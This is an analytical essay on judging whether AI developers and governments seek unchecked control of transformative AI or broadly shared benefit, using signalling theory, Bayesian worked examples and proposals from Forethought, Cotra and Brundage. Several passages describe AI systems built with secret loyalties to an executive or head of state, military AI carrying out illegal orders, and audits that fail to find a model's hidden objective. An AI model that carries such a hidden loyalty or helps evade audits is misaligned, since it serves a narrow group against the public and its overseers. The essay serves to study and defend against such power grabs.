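# Telling actors who seek control of transformative AI from those who seek broad benefit

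## What the question is and why an actor's word does not settle it

Transformative AI is AI that could change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A few companies are trying to build it, and governments want a say in who may use it and for what. Both commonly promise that everyone will gain. Legislators, employees, customers and foreign states have to decide how far to believe this without access to anyone's private intentions. They can observe conduct, such as whom a company lets into its systems, which rules it lobbies for, who can dismiss its chief executive, and which promises it drops. Inferring aims from conduct is hard and some inferences will be wrong, so outsiders also need to consider what can limit an actor they have misjudged.

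The comparison with industry is about power as much as wealth. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens with the example of Britain, whose early lead in the Industrial Revolution helped it build a global empire. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could permit something more extreme, because the owner of a capable system can copy it indefinitely, and one person with enough computing power could direct an army of copies.

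### Control, power and broad benefit

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It treats control as always relative to somebody, so one group can be in control while another, in the same situation, has lost it. The phrase "keeping AI under human control" makes this easy to miss. If a head of state's military AI carries out his every order, he has kept control of it, but the legislature that wanted to stop him has not.

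In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power is concentrated when a few people hold power that the rest can no longer contest. Stead and Hobbs call this concentration extreme only if AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

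The last two requirements matter a good deal. By Stead and Hobbs' figures, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Those are large shares, but a court, a rival or a parliament may still be able to do something about them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that wide diffusion of dangerous capabilities is not automatically safe either. Much depends on whether the powerful have to answer for their decisions and whether others can challenge them.

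A benefit-seeking actor wants the gains of transformative AI widely shared and accepts checks on its own power. A control-seeking actor wants lasting power over the technology, with no one else able to check that power. Even if its plan is kind, an actor that would give every household free medicine but answer to no one counts as control-seeking.

The actors are the developers, their executives and investors, heads of state, and military and civil officials. 80,000 Hours describes how several of them could take power. People inside a developer could deploy systems that secretly serve them, or use unreleased systems to amass enough resources to overwhelm other centres of power. Officers could stage a coup with weapons that always follow orders. Political leaders, elected or not, could use surveillance and law enforcement to make challengers harmless. Investors have a less direct part, since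 they supply the money and may hold votes or board seats. Chin and colleagues treat groups as containing smaller entities with goals of their own, so a founder, a board and a shareholder may want different things from the same company.

### How control could become decisive

Rulers have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can stall, and workers can strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines what happens when AI removes this dependence and identifies three risk factors.

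The first is an AI workforce loyal to institutional leaders, meaning that its developers have trained it to put the orders of one person or small group first. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management argues successfully that these would hurt productivity. The finished system therefore follows unethical but legal instructions, including one to tamper with the next generation of systems. In another scenario, a head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for military robots to obey him. The military trains them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first, and in some circumstances they carry out his illegal orders. Leaders do have legitimate authority, so it is hard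 to specify when a machine should refuse them without making it less useful for ordinary work.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its declared purpose. Forethought considers executives at a leading developer the most likely source. A chief executive who has replaced researchers with obedient AI could order it to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that. Systems with the same loyalty could eventually reach the government and the army, and inspecting them only when the military buys them might be years too late. In 2025 Forethought judged that inserting such a loyalty unnoticed into a prominent system would be very difficult, because it required a lot of technical work by many people. Automated research would replace those people, and outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company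 they were auditing.

Exclusive access means that only a small group can use certain AI capabilities. One developer may gain it over others when rising costs drive competitors out or a government merges projects into one. It can also arise within a developer. A company may keep its best tools for hacking or weapons design from the public for sound safety reasons, and then from most of its staff, while the chief executive or a senior official insists on an exemption. Whoever has this access could use it to create the other two conditions, by asking the AI for political advice on getting obedient systems into the army or by hiding a loyalty in a system that nobody else has the skill to detect.

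These arguments all rest on scenarios. In April 2025 Forethought said that each risk factor depended on AI far more capable than the systems available then, and that AI systems with open or secret loyalties become dangerous mainly once governments and militaries deploy them widely.

Exclusive access matters less when the leading developer has close rivals, as leaders have had so far. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its index for roughly a year after March 2023 and that no model since has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen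 months.

Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* why a lead of only a few months could still be dangerous. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, each month brings more progress than the last, so the same few months produce a much larger gap in capability. She thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI contributes as much as humans to AI research would soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Police forces and armies trying to defend themselves against that company's AI might then have to rely on the same company's AI.

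A toy calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) shows the mechanism, though for economies rather than AI systems. Let an economy grow as $E(t) = e^{t^n}$ with $n$ greater than 1, which is faster than exponential. A leader on the same curve, ahead by a time $c$, has an economy larger by the factor

$$R(t) = e^{(t+c)^n - t^n}.$$

With $n = 2$ and $c = 1$ the exponent is $2t + 1$, so the leader is about 20 times larger at $t = 1$ and about 150 times larger at $t = 2$, even though it is still one unit of time ahead and has done nothing cleverer than its rival. With ordinary exponential growth ($n = 1$), the ratio would stay at about 2.7. The conclusion therefore depends on the shape of the growth curve, which people dispute.

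Cotra describes the dispute over how quickly AI will advance technology in *Not all short timelines are created equal*. The fast view is that full automation of AI research leads to vastly superhuman AI within months, and to centuries' worth of new technology soon after. The slow view is that the feedback loop can't begin until machines can also make chips and build power plants, though that would still take only years. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly or just keep it from stagnating. A six-month lead would probably be decisive if it produced weapons centuries ahead of anyone else's, but it would matter very little if the sceptics are right.

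In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of fifty because work in the physical world needs capital and runs into practical barriers that software does not. If he is right, a secret drone army built by robots is a remote prospect. His objection applies less to hacking or political persuasion, which need few factories. Forethought also points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

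### Why promises do not separate the types

OpenAI's 2018 charter declared that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (Euronews, 2026). In its newer *Our principles*, the company promises to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". It repeated that promise to lawmakers in its June *public policy agenda* (2026).

A founder who sincerely wants transformative AI to bring broad benefit will publish a statement saying so. A founder who wants lasting, unchecked control will publish the same statement, because admitting his aim could drive away engineers who can work elsewhere and customers who do not want to depend on him, and could prompt regulators to step in. Such a statement is cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making it falsely. Since either founder would make it, it gives a reader no reason to change her beliefs about the founder's aims.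 She could learn more from a costly signal, which is an act that a founder with other aims would lose too much by taking.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that OpenAI's chief executive contrasts concentrated power with access for end users and does not mention a landscape of competing providers. On that reading, OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still present itself as a force for decentralisation. The principles also call for key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes and not by AI laboratories alone. An actor seeking control could make the same promise to accept checks until someone asked them to hand over a decision.

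Self-criticism does not settle an actor's motives, even though it seems to run against the actor's interest. Candour also wins trust, and a company that competes on its reputation for responsibility may profit from it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that after authoritarian governments "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He admitted that this was awkward for someone in his job to say. A sincerely worried executive and a skilful competitor could equally well have written this. One critic, in UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*, takes roughly the second view and reads the essay as casting Anthropic as the honest broker.

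Statements are useful evidence in one direction, since an actor who openly demands unchecked control has given good reason to believe him. Political leaders are more likely than executives to make such a demand because they can make it sound lawful. For example, a president who insists that government AI put his directives first can point to his election.

### Three motives behind the same position

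Some people want control for its own sake. In Forethought's clearest fictional example, a head of state takes personal charge of a huge AI workforce, uses it to win elections by landslides and prosecute opponents, and finally dissolves the legislature, with no stated purpose beyond his own rule.

Other actors want control as a means to a good outcome. In another of Forethought's scenarios, Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project and fears that Pentagon officials will weaponise his work, so he has every new system built with a secret loyalty to him. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and promises a "more rational governance structure". Each step has a reason that a decent person might give, but Reeves is still a control-seeking actor because he has made sure that nobody can correct him if he is wrong about what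 is rational.

People can also gain control while pursuing something else. According to Forethought, frontier AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market in which huge initial costs and the low cost of serving each further customer favour one or a few suppliers. Stead and Hobbs describe a possible path to dominance in which a developer sells its AI to everyone and still captures almost all of the economic gain. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said that power in his own industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with it.

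Amodei has a stake in the matter, and blaming competition is convenient for anyone who is winning. A critic at UIC Law Library objects that he treats the commercial race as beyond anyone's control when leaders like him choose to run it. The objection is partly right. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, but it still decides who gets access to its systems and who can overrule its leaders, and competition dictates those decisions less than it dictates the company's pace.

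If all these people end up with the same unchecked power, the public under them may not care how they got it, and Stead and Hobbs leave motive out of their definition. The difference in motive matters earlier, while others can still act. Someone who wants control for its own sake will fight any effective check, so others have to keep him out of the position or remove him from it. Someone like Reeves may welcome oversight for years, then evade it when it blocks an outcome he thinks vital, so his good record is a poor guide to what he will do then. An executive driven to the top by competition might readily accept a limit that also bound her rivals. Replacing her would achieve little, because her successor would face the same costs and competition.

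Motive also changes how one should interpret an ambiguous act. A developer that withholds a powerful hacking system may be protecting the public, reserving an advantage for its executives, or both. A leader's wish for obedient AI is no clearer as evidence of motive. Forethought notes that such systems serve the immediate interests of presidents and executives whether or not they intend to seize power later. Observers will accuse many people falsely if they treat every such act as a bid for domination, and will miss those using safety as cover if they accept every safety reason at face value.

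Motives also change. Forethought suspects that many actors are opportunists who would seize power only if they found themselves able to, and gives this as one reason for having safeguards in place beforehand. Even a perfect reading of such a person's present intentions would find no intention to seize power until the opportunity had arrived.

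## Theory: when conduct reveals intention

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that the head of an AI company is a control-seeker and a 70% chance that she is a benefit-seeker. The company then does something that bears on the question. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the legislator's new estimate:

$$P(C \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(a \mid C)\,P(C) + P(a \mid B)\,P(B)}$$

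Here $C$ means that the actor seeks control, $B$ means that she seeks broad benefit, and $a$ is the act. The updated estimate depends only on the starting estimate and how often each type would do $a$.

A promise that everyone will gain from AI is cheap talk. Both types make it equally often, so the estimate stays at 30%. Now take an act that 60% of benefit-seekers perform and only 15% of control-seekers. Once the company has performed it, the estimate falls to about 10%:

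$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.3}{0.15 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.045}{0.465} \approx 0.10$$

Failing to act is also evidence. If the company had the chance to act and didn't, the estimated probability that it seeks control rises to about 48%, because 85% of control-seekers would have passed up that chance, compared with only 40% of benefit-seekers.

A second act with the same likelihoods would bring the estimate below 3%, but only if the two acts were independent, which they often aren't. A company that publishes its safety tests to win government contracts may appoint outside advisers for the same reason, in which case the appointment adds little evidence beyond what publishing the tests already provided.

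### When a commitment separates the two types

Nobody has a sample of known control-seekers in which to count these frequencies, so an observer has to estimate them from what each type of actor would gain or lose by an act.

Say that being trusted is worth 10 to either type, in lighter regulation, willing staff and loyal customers. A company can earn that trust by giving an outside body the power to block its releases. This costs a benefit-seeker 4, mostly in delay. It costs a control-seeker 15, because the outside body stands between him and the thing he wants. The benefit-seeker commits and comes out 6 ahead. The control-seeker would end up 5 behind, so he declines, and anyone who sees the commitment can tell which type made it. In general the types separate when

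$$c_B < V < c_C,$$

where $V$ is the value of being trusted and $c_B$ and $c_C$ are what the commitment costs a benefit-seeker and a control-seeker.

Now make the commitment revocable, so that the actor may later be able to undo it at little cost. If the control-seeker expects to escape with probability $r$, his expected cost drops from 15 to $15(1-r)$, and imitation pays once

$$15(1-r) < 10, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

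If he has an even chance of escaping the commitment, he expects to give up 7.5 for something worth 10. Both types then commit, and the legislator's estimate is back at 30%, even though the announcement may be word for word the same. She would learn more from who has to agree before the company can withdraw, and how long withdrawal would take, than from the size of the concession.

Whether an action reveals an actor's intentions depends on how much a dishonest actor would lose by taking it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) makes this point about states, and adds that an honest sender need not lose anything. A company that gives up a billion dollars has revealed nothing about its aims if a control-seeker would have done the same. Large losses for honest actors make intentions harder to tell apart. If the benefit-seeker lost 12 instead of 4 by accepting the outside veto,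 she would decline it too, and her refusal would look just like the control-seeker's.

Some signals work because they are hard to fake. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, borrows two examples from biology. A Thomson's gazelle jumps high in the air when it sees a predator, which a slow or sick animal can't do convincingly. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs have evolved the same colours, so predators have less reason to heed them. Rosenstock treats a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it as two views of the same thing, since either keeps imitators out. A page of ethical principles is easy to copy, like the frogs' colours. Letting sceptical auditors run their own tests for a year is harder to fake, though a company could still steer them away from its most capable system.

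### Four ways to bear a cost

International relations scholars had long recognised two kinds of costly signal, tying one's hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs and reducible costs. The four differ in when the actor incurs the cost and whether her later conduct changes it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

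| Mechanism | When the actor pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | She pays only if she breaks the commitment | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
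| Reducible costs | At once | She can recover some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |

Tied hands, which penalise an actor only for breaking a commitment, suit an honest actor best because she never breaks it. They work only if someone can detect a breach and punish it. Sunk and instalment costs don't require such enforcement, but they fall on both honest and dishonest actors, so they are informative only when one type is more willing to bear them than the other.

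Quek's example of a reducible cost is a government's spending on bomb shelters. The shelters are expensive now but lower the cost of fighting later, so a government that intends to fight recovers part of the expense. Interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, presumably fit this pattern. A developer will get more use out of investing in them if it intends to submit its systems to inspection than if it intends to keep inspectors out. In Quek's experiments, every mechanism could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

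CSET also warns that audiences misread signals. Some signals are unintentional, and companies may judge their costs quite differently from governments. When the United States government promotes "democratic AI", meaning AI designed around human rights and civil liberties, it commits itself to certain values, but it also risks alienating partners who don't share them and invites charges of hypocrisy. The details that would convince an outsider may also be private or help an attacker, so a benefit-seeker can have a decent reason to withhold them. Refusing to disclose should therefore usually move the estimate less than the 48% in the example above.

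### Signals of benefit and signals of harmlessness

Rosenstock uses the term "beneficence signalling" for all the ways AI developers can convey that their technology and how they build it are conducive to socially beneficial outcomes. Public statements and agreements to independent audits count, as does anything else visible, including what a company doesn't do. A company therefore can't choose which of its actions outsiders will take as evidence.

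She argues that a stated commitment, even a sincere one, cannot signal ethical intent by itself. The employees who draft a company's principles may believe in them, but the document may be useless for predicting what the company will do if nothing in its structure or market holds it to those principles. Observers therefore need to ask more than whether the drafters are lying.

Signals can also become less informative once they are rewarded. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and the story that a British colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Suppose that 60% of benefit-seekers and 15% of control-seekers publish safety tests. If governments start to favour companies that publish, more control-seekers will do so, and once their rate also reaches 60%, publishing will no longer help tell the two groups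 apart. The policy may still be worthwhile, since the tests themselves can be useful.

Rosenstock says that intentions "are not the sorts of things that can be detected", and advises outsiders to look for dispositions and incentives instead. Her argument doesn't need so strong a claim. If one type of actor is four times as likely as the other to perform an act, the act is evidence about type, whether the type is called an intention or a disposition. Her advice is still sound. She compares regulators to teachers whose students can have a chatbot write their essays. A teacher can police the students, or set work that they can do well only by learning something. Rosenstock thinks the second approach is also more likely to work with companies, which would mean making demands that a self-interested firm can meet most easily by behaving well. Outsiders who manage this no longer have to know what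 the firm's leaders want.

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the American election of 2024, asks for something more modest than proof of good intentions. By benign he means that a system or organisation is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should be highly confident of four things:

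- The developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or let thieves steal technology that could cause one.
- Its statements about risks and how it reduces them are complete and accurate.
- Its statements about how people use its technology, and what it forbids, are complete and accurate too.
- It is not planning to harm others intentionally, and if that changed, outsiders would see signs early enough to respond.

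The last condition recognizes that an honest developer may become a dangerous one. Nobody can guarantee that this won't happen, so the condition requires only a warning, which outsiders can try to arrange.

Brundage sees two main obstacles. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can do harmless and harmful work. Volkswagen managed to cheat on emissions even though cars are a much narrower technology. Second, the evidence that would reassure outsiders may expose trade secrets, private data or military secrets. He contrasts these obstacles with the history of arms control. Nuclear rivals have let each other's inspectors into weapons facilities, and inspectors visit chemical factories without giving away the owners' intellectual property.

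His plan has five parts. Researchers should first work out what information would show that a developer is benign without revealing too much else. Governments should track computing power closely enough to rule out large illicit projects, because nobody will trust an actor that might have a second, hidden programme. They should combine inspection and regulation with an international system of rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on the bounties that the American securities regulator pays for reports of fraud. Research should make these steps easier, and high-profile trials should test whether they work. His model for the trials is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions.

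A developer could pass Brundage's tests without being a benefit-seeker, and he says that being benign is often a lower standard than society should set. He leaves economic harm out of the definition, so a company that took nearly all the gains from AI for itself could still count as benign. The fourth test also has a gap, because someone like Reeves in Forethought's scenario could sincerely deny that he was planning to harm anyone.

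### The patient control-seeker

All of this assumes that an actor who seeks control must sacrifice a lot to behave well. But such an actor may sacrifice little while they need other people's trust, and may stop behaving well once they no longer need it. This is the most serious objection to inferring aims from conduct, and it applies especially to transformative AI, which might one day free its owner from needing anyone.

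In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the objection as it applies to states. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival if it gained an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They identify two difficulties. The power shift problem is that the gains from dominance may be far larger than any sacrifice an actor makes today. The type shift problem is that aims change, either because new people take charge or because power changes the people who have it.

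The power shift breaks an assumption in the worked example, where trust was worth 10 to both types. If trust is a control-seeker's route to lasting power, it may be worth 100 to him and still only 10 to a benefit-seeker. A commitment that costs him 15 then no longer deters him, even if it is irreversible. Patell and Guest make the corresponding argument about sunk costs. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it also gains the chance to dominate, so it will always be willing to bear any cost the restrained state will bear. They reach the same conclusion about instalment costs.

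Tying hands works somewhat better, but it depends on someone punishing a broken promise. Voters may not mind their leaders breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries may have no way to punish a state that has become more powerful than they are. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still have some downside, since a government might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

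That leaves reducible costs, which Patell and Guest consider among the more promising signals. The United States might put assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. An aggressive government could wait out an escrow that ended on a fixed date, so they suggest housing many of the country's AI chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over. Americans could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. The stake would have to be enormous, because a sum that looks huge today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. The United States might also try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and its own adversary at the same time.

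More ambitiously, an actor could try to make the feared act impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, a state might build only AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. But developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and rivals would need to confirm that no secret systems existed. The guarantee would also have to cover every later system that the first ones helped build. And an AI that never worked on weapons could still do research that someone else used to build one.

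An AI developer's commitments are more credible today than those of a state that nobody can resist, because the developer is still subject to courts and depends on suppliers, staff and customers. As those constraints weaken, its position becomes more like that of such a state. Patell and Guest also say their hardest case is probably more demanding than reality. A rival may doubt that overwhelming advantage is possible, or that the United States is on course to get it, in which case partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. Similarly, a legislator deciding how closely to supervise a company doesn't need certainty about its leaders, because a 10% risk calls for different treatment from a 48% risk.

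She shouldn't treat a long run of good conduct as a costly signal. If, while weak, a control-seeker behaves well on 95% of occasions and a benefit-seeker on 98%, ten good performances in a row lower her estimate of the probability that he seeks control only from 30% to about 24%. A single act that control-seekers perform 15% of the time and benefit-seekers 60% of the time would lower it far more.

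Yoder finds the same pattern among rising states. A state with hostile aims cooperates while it is weak, because revealing those aims would provoke stronger states to hold it back. In the early 2000s China had not seriously challenged the American-led order, but American observers realised that even a hostile China would have behaved that way to keep growing, so they could infer little about its intentions from its good conduct.

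It is also often hard to know which of an actor's goals an act serves. China may want the islands of the South China Sea for resources or national identity, which matter little to the United States, or to control shipping, which matters a great deal. A state with hostile aims will claim the harmless motive, as Germany did in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. Someone judging an AI company likewise has to decide which issues count. A company might give every school in the country cheap access but refuse any compromise over who commands its most capable systems. The cheap access would be weak evidence about whether the company seeks control, because a company that does could offer it without giving up any control.

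Some control-seekers are too impatient to wait, though, and their conduct will expose them. Yoder notes that in formal models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently reveal themselves early, because they value what they want enough to pursue it at once even if others then oppose them. The hardest actors to identify under this theory are those who want a great deal and can wait for it.

### Whether anyone can know a state's intentions

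Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether states can ever discern each other's intentions. Offensive realists, who hold that states compete for power because no authority above them can protect them, are pessimistic. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions. His later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, re-examines supposed cases of mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906, and concludes that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and therefore competed for security. *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) responds to his 2014 article.

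*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out and then tests the game on which Kydd's case rests. Two players meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. A benign player values mutual cooperation at 2 and taking advantage of a cooperative partner at 1. For a hostile player, these values are reversed. A player of either type loses 1 if the other player takes advantage of them and gets 0 if neither cooperates. Neither player knows the other's type. The payoffs of the first meeting are multiplied by $\alpha$, so a small $\alpha$ means that little is at stake in the first meeting compared with the second.

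Rosato's side sees a trap here, which its members call the Goldilocks problem. If the first stakes are low, hostile players cooperate too and cooperation proves nothing. If they are high, even benign players are afraid to cooperate. Kydd's answer is that some range of stakes always lies in between. Working through the payoffs above, with $t$ for the probability that the other player is benign and $t$ below one half, the types separate when

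$$2t < \alpha < \frac{2t}{1-2t}.$$

Above the lower limit, a hostile player would rather grab what he can now than wait, and below the upper limit, a benign player will risk cooperating. If $t$ is one third, the first meeting must matter between two thirds as much and twice as much as the second. The range never vanishes, as Kydd says, but it gets very narrow when $t$ is small. At $t = 0.05$ it runs from 0.10 to 0.11, and governments can't set the stakes of a negotiation that precisely.

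The legislator starts with 70% trust, so the lower limit, $2t$, is 1.4. In this game, a hostile player will therefore behave well at first unless today's prize is more than 1.4 times as valuable as tomorrow's. If tomorrow's prize is control of transformative AI, almost nothing on offer today is nearly as valuable. High trust makes waiting more attractive, because a trusting partner is easier to exploit later.

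Yoder and Haynes put the game to 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. Cooperation was more informative when it was costlier. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first stakes were a fifth of the later ones, and nearly 85% when they were twice as large. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round after intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory implies, but much less often than it predicts, even though the experimenters had chosen conditions to favour cooperation. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60–80% of benign pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar a round are very different from governments or AI companies. The result is still evidence against both extreme positions, because the players learned from costly conduct but distrust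 kept many of them from cooperating with partners who meant well.

Assuming the worst also has drawbacks. The International Security policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, based on Rosato's article, describes how states that cannot be confident of each other's peaceful intentions build up their forces and set off arms races. If AI developers all assume that their rivals want domination, they have a similar reason to hurry.

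Yoder rejects the view that reassurance is impossible and suggests two ways to learn more from conduct. One is to loosen a constraint and see how the actor responds, as when a declining power withdraws from a region to see what the rising one does there. This could expose an impatient actor, but a patient one would let a small opportunity pass. The other is to hedge unconditionally, keeping some limits in place however well the actor behaves, so that pretending brings a smaller reward. Suppose such limits cut the value of being trusted in the earlier example from 10 to 5. The control-seeker would then need a chance of escape above two-thirds, rather than one-third, for imitation to be worthwhile. The benefit-seeker, who gives up 4 by committing, would still gain overall. If the limits were so tight that trust was worth less than 4, she would stop committing too, and outsiders would learn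 nothing about either of them.

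## Criteria proposed for judging an actor

Several authors have published lists of what a trustworthy AI developer or government would do. Most wanted to make it harder for anyone to seize power, and few set out to test an actor's intentions. The main exception is the windfall clause, a binding promise to share extreme profits, which its designers offer partly as evidence of a company's intentions.

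An observer can still test actors by watching who accepts a safeguard, provided that a control-seeker would give up much more by accepting it than a benefit-seeker would.

### Forethought's countermeasures

Forethought recommends rules on how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider spread of information, authority and access. The rules would go into model specifications, which describe how a developer's AI should behave, and into government contracts for buying AI. They would require AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI. Armed forces would buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no individual would command enough of it to stage a coup.

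Developers can easily write an insincere specification, so its omissions matter. Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so a company could promise law-abiding AI without ruling one out. An honest developer may also be vague, because it is unclear what an AI system should do when officials make contradictory claims about the law. The form of a rule also matters, because companies can quickly adopt or drop an internal policy, while laws are hard to pass or repeal.

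Forethought wants AI systems checked for secret loyalties through alignment audits, which investigate whether a system has hidden objectives. It cites a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which a team that could only query a model failed to find its hidden objective, while the teams with access to the training data succeeded. An executive with something to hide could therefore commission an audit that only allows queries and publish the clean result. Forethought would give auditors access to the model's inner workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and its history of changes.

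Forethought also wants security that holds against a company's own senior executives. Using a model without its safeguards could require several people's permission, and different teams could control different stages of development. Developers could take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places, so that others could detect tampering. These may be the most informative measures on the list, because both types of actor want to keep foreign spies out, but only a control-seeker loses something important to him if the chief executive cannot alter a model alone. Forethought admits that many security measures slow work down, and that the logs they create could become evidence in court.

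On transparency, Forethought asks developers to disclose what their systems can do, including systems used only internally, and who uses them for what. When some of this must stay secret, it wants developers to inform a significant number of employees, officials, independent experts and legislators from all the major parties. This makes secrecy easier to judge, because a company with a real security reason for not publishing can still brief the opposition. A company that briefs only the president's staff needs to give another reason.

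Decision-making should be divided too. Forethought suggests strong independent boards, a continued role for employees even after AI could replace them, and contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous projects. A leader can create the appearance of much of this by choosing the board himself.

Who gets access to an AI capability should depend on the capability. Several government bodies would oversee weapons design, people defending critical systems would get powerful hacking tools first, and employees and auditors would share access to the tools for AI research. Everyone would normally have access to strategic advice. A company that withholds weapons design from the public would still meet this criterion, but not if it kept its best political-strategy AI for its chief executive.

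### Davidson's warning signs

Tom Davidson, one of the report's authors, listed some risk indicators in the Future of Life Institute interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, though he said he had no amazing answer. He would watch the gap in capability between the top developers, and between them and openly available models. He would also watch individual AI companies' revenues, how widely they share their systems, and how far AI has replaced people in government and the armed forces. Where it has, he wants to know how well the systems resist orders to break the law, and whether Congress, the courts or the public can see how companies and officials use dangerous capabilities. He also includes the usual measures of democratic health, such as fair elections, press freedom, censorship and surveillance.

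Most of these indicators show whether an actor could seize power, but they provide little evidence of whether it wants to. For example, a company can have a large lead because its researchers are good. Evidence about aims comes from an actor's choices, such as automating a ministry before anyone has settled what its AI must refuse to do.

Davidson also distinguishes between setting limits on AI and making it loyal to someone. A government that makes all AI systems obey the head of state gains the means to stage a coup, while one that only forbids them all to help with coups does not. The same distinction applies to a company that says it needs control over its models for safety.

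In another interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how a head of state can carry out a coup from within by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists and changing the law to move power into his own office. The process is gradual, so observers may not agree that a coup has happened until near the end. Davidson also thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Clean audits of most systems therefore give only limited reassurance.

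### What a company keeps for itself

Cotra demands that AI companies sell to anyone whatever models they use internally, and that they train those models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls should make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train the models differently. She prefers these measures to keeping several companies at the same level, which is hard to engineer and leaves less slack for safety work because the race is tighter. A third party would have to verify that companies meet these demands.

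Under Cotra's test, an inspector can measure the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it sells. An actor seeking control could still comply in name by setting a prohibitive price or by keeping most of the computing power for his own copies. The test also conflicts with Forethought's advice on dangerous capabilities. A developer that withholds a powerful hacking model from sale but shares it with several outside defenders fails Cotra's test but passes Forethought's.

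Obedience to the law protects the public only as well as the law itself does. One reader of Cotra's essay thought a government was likely to nationalise AI companies partly or fully, which would give the executive branch great influence over the models' values and which models the public gets. In that case, a company's chief executive would no longer be the main person to guard against.

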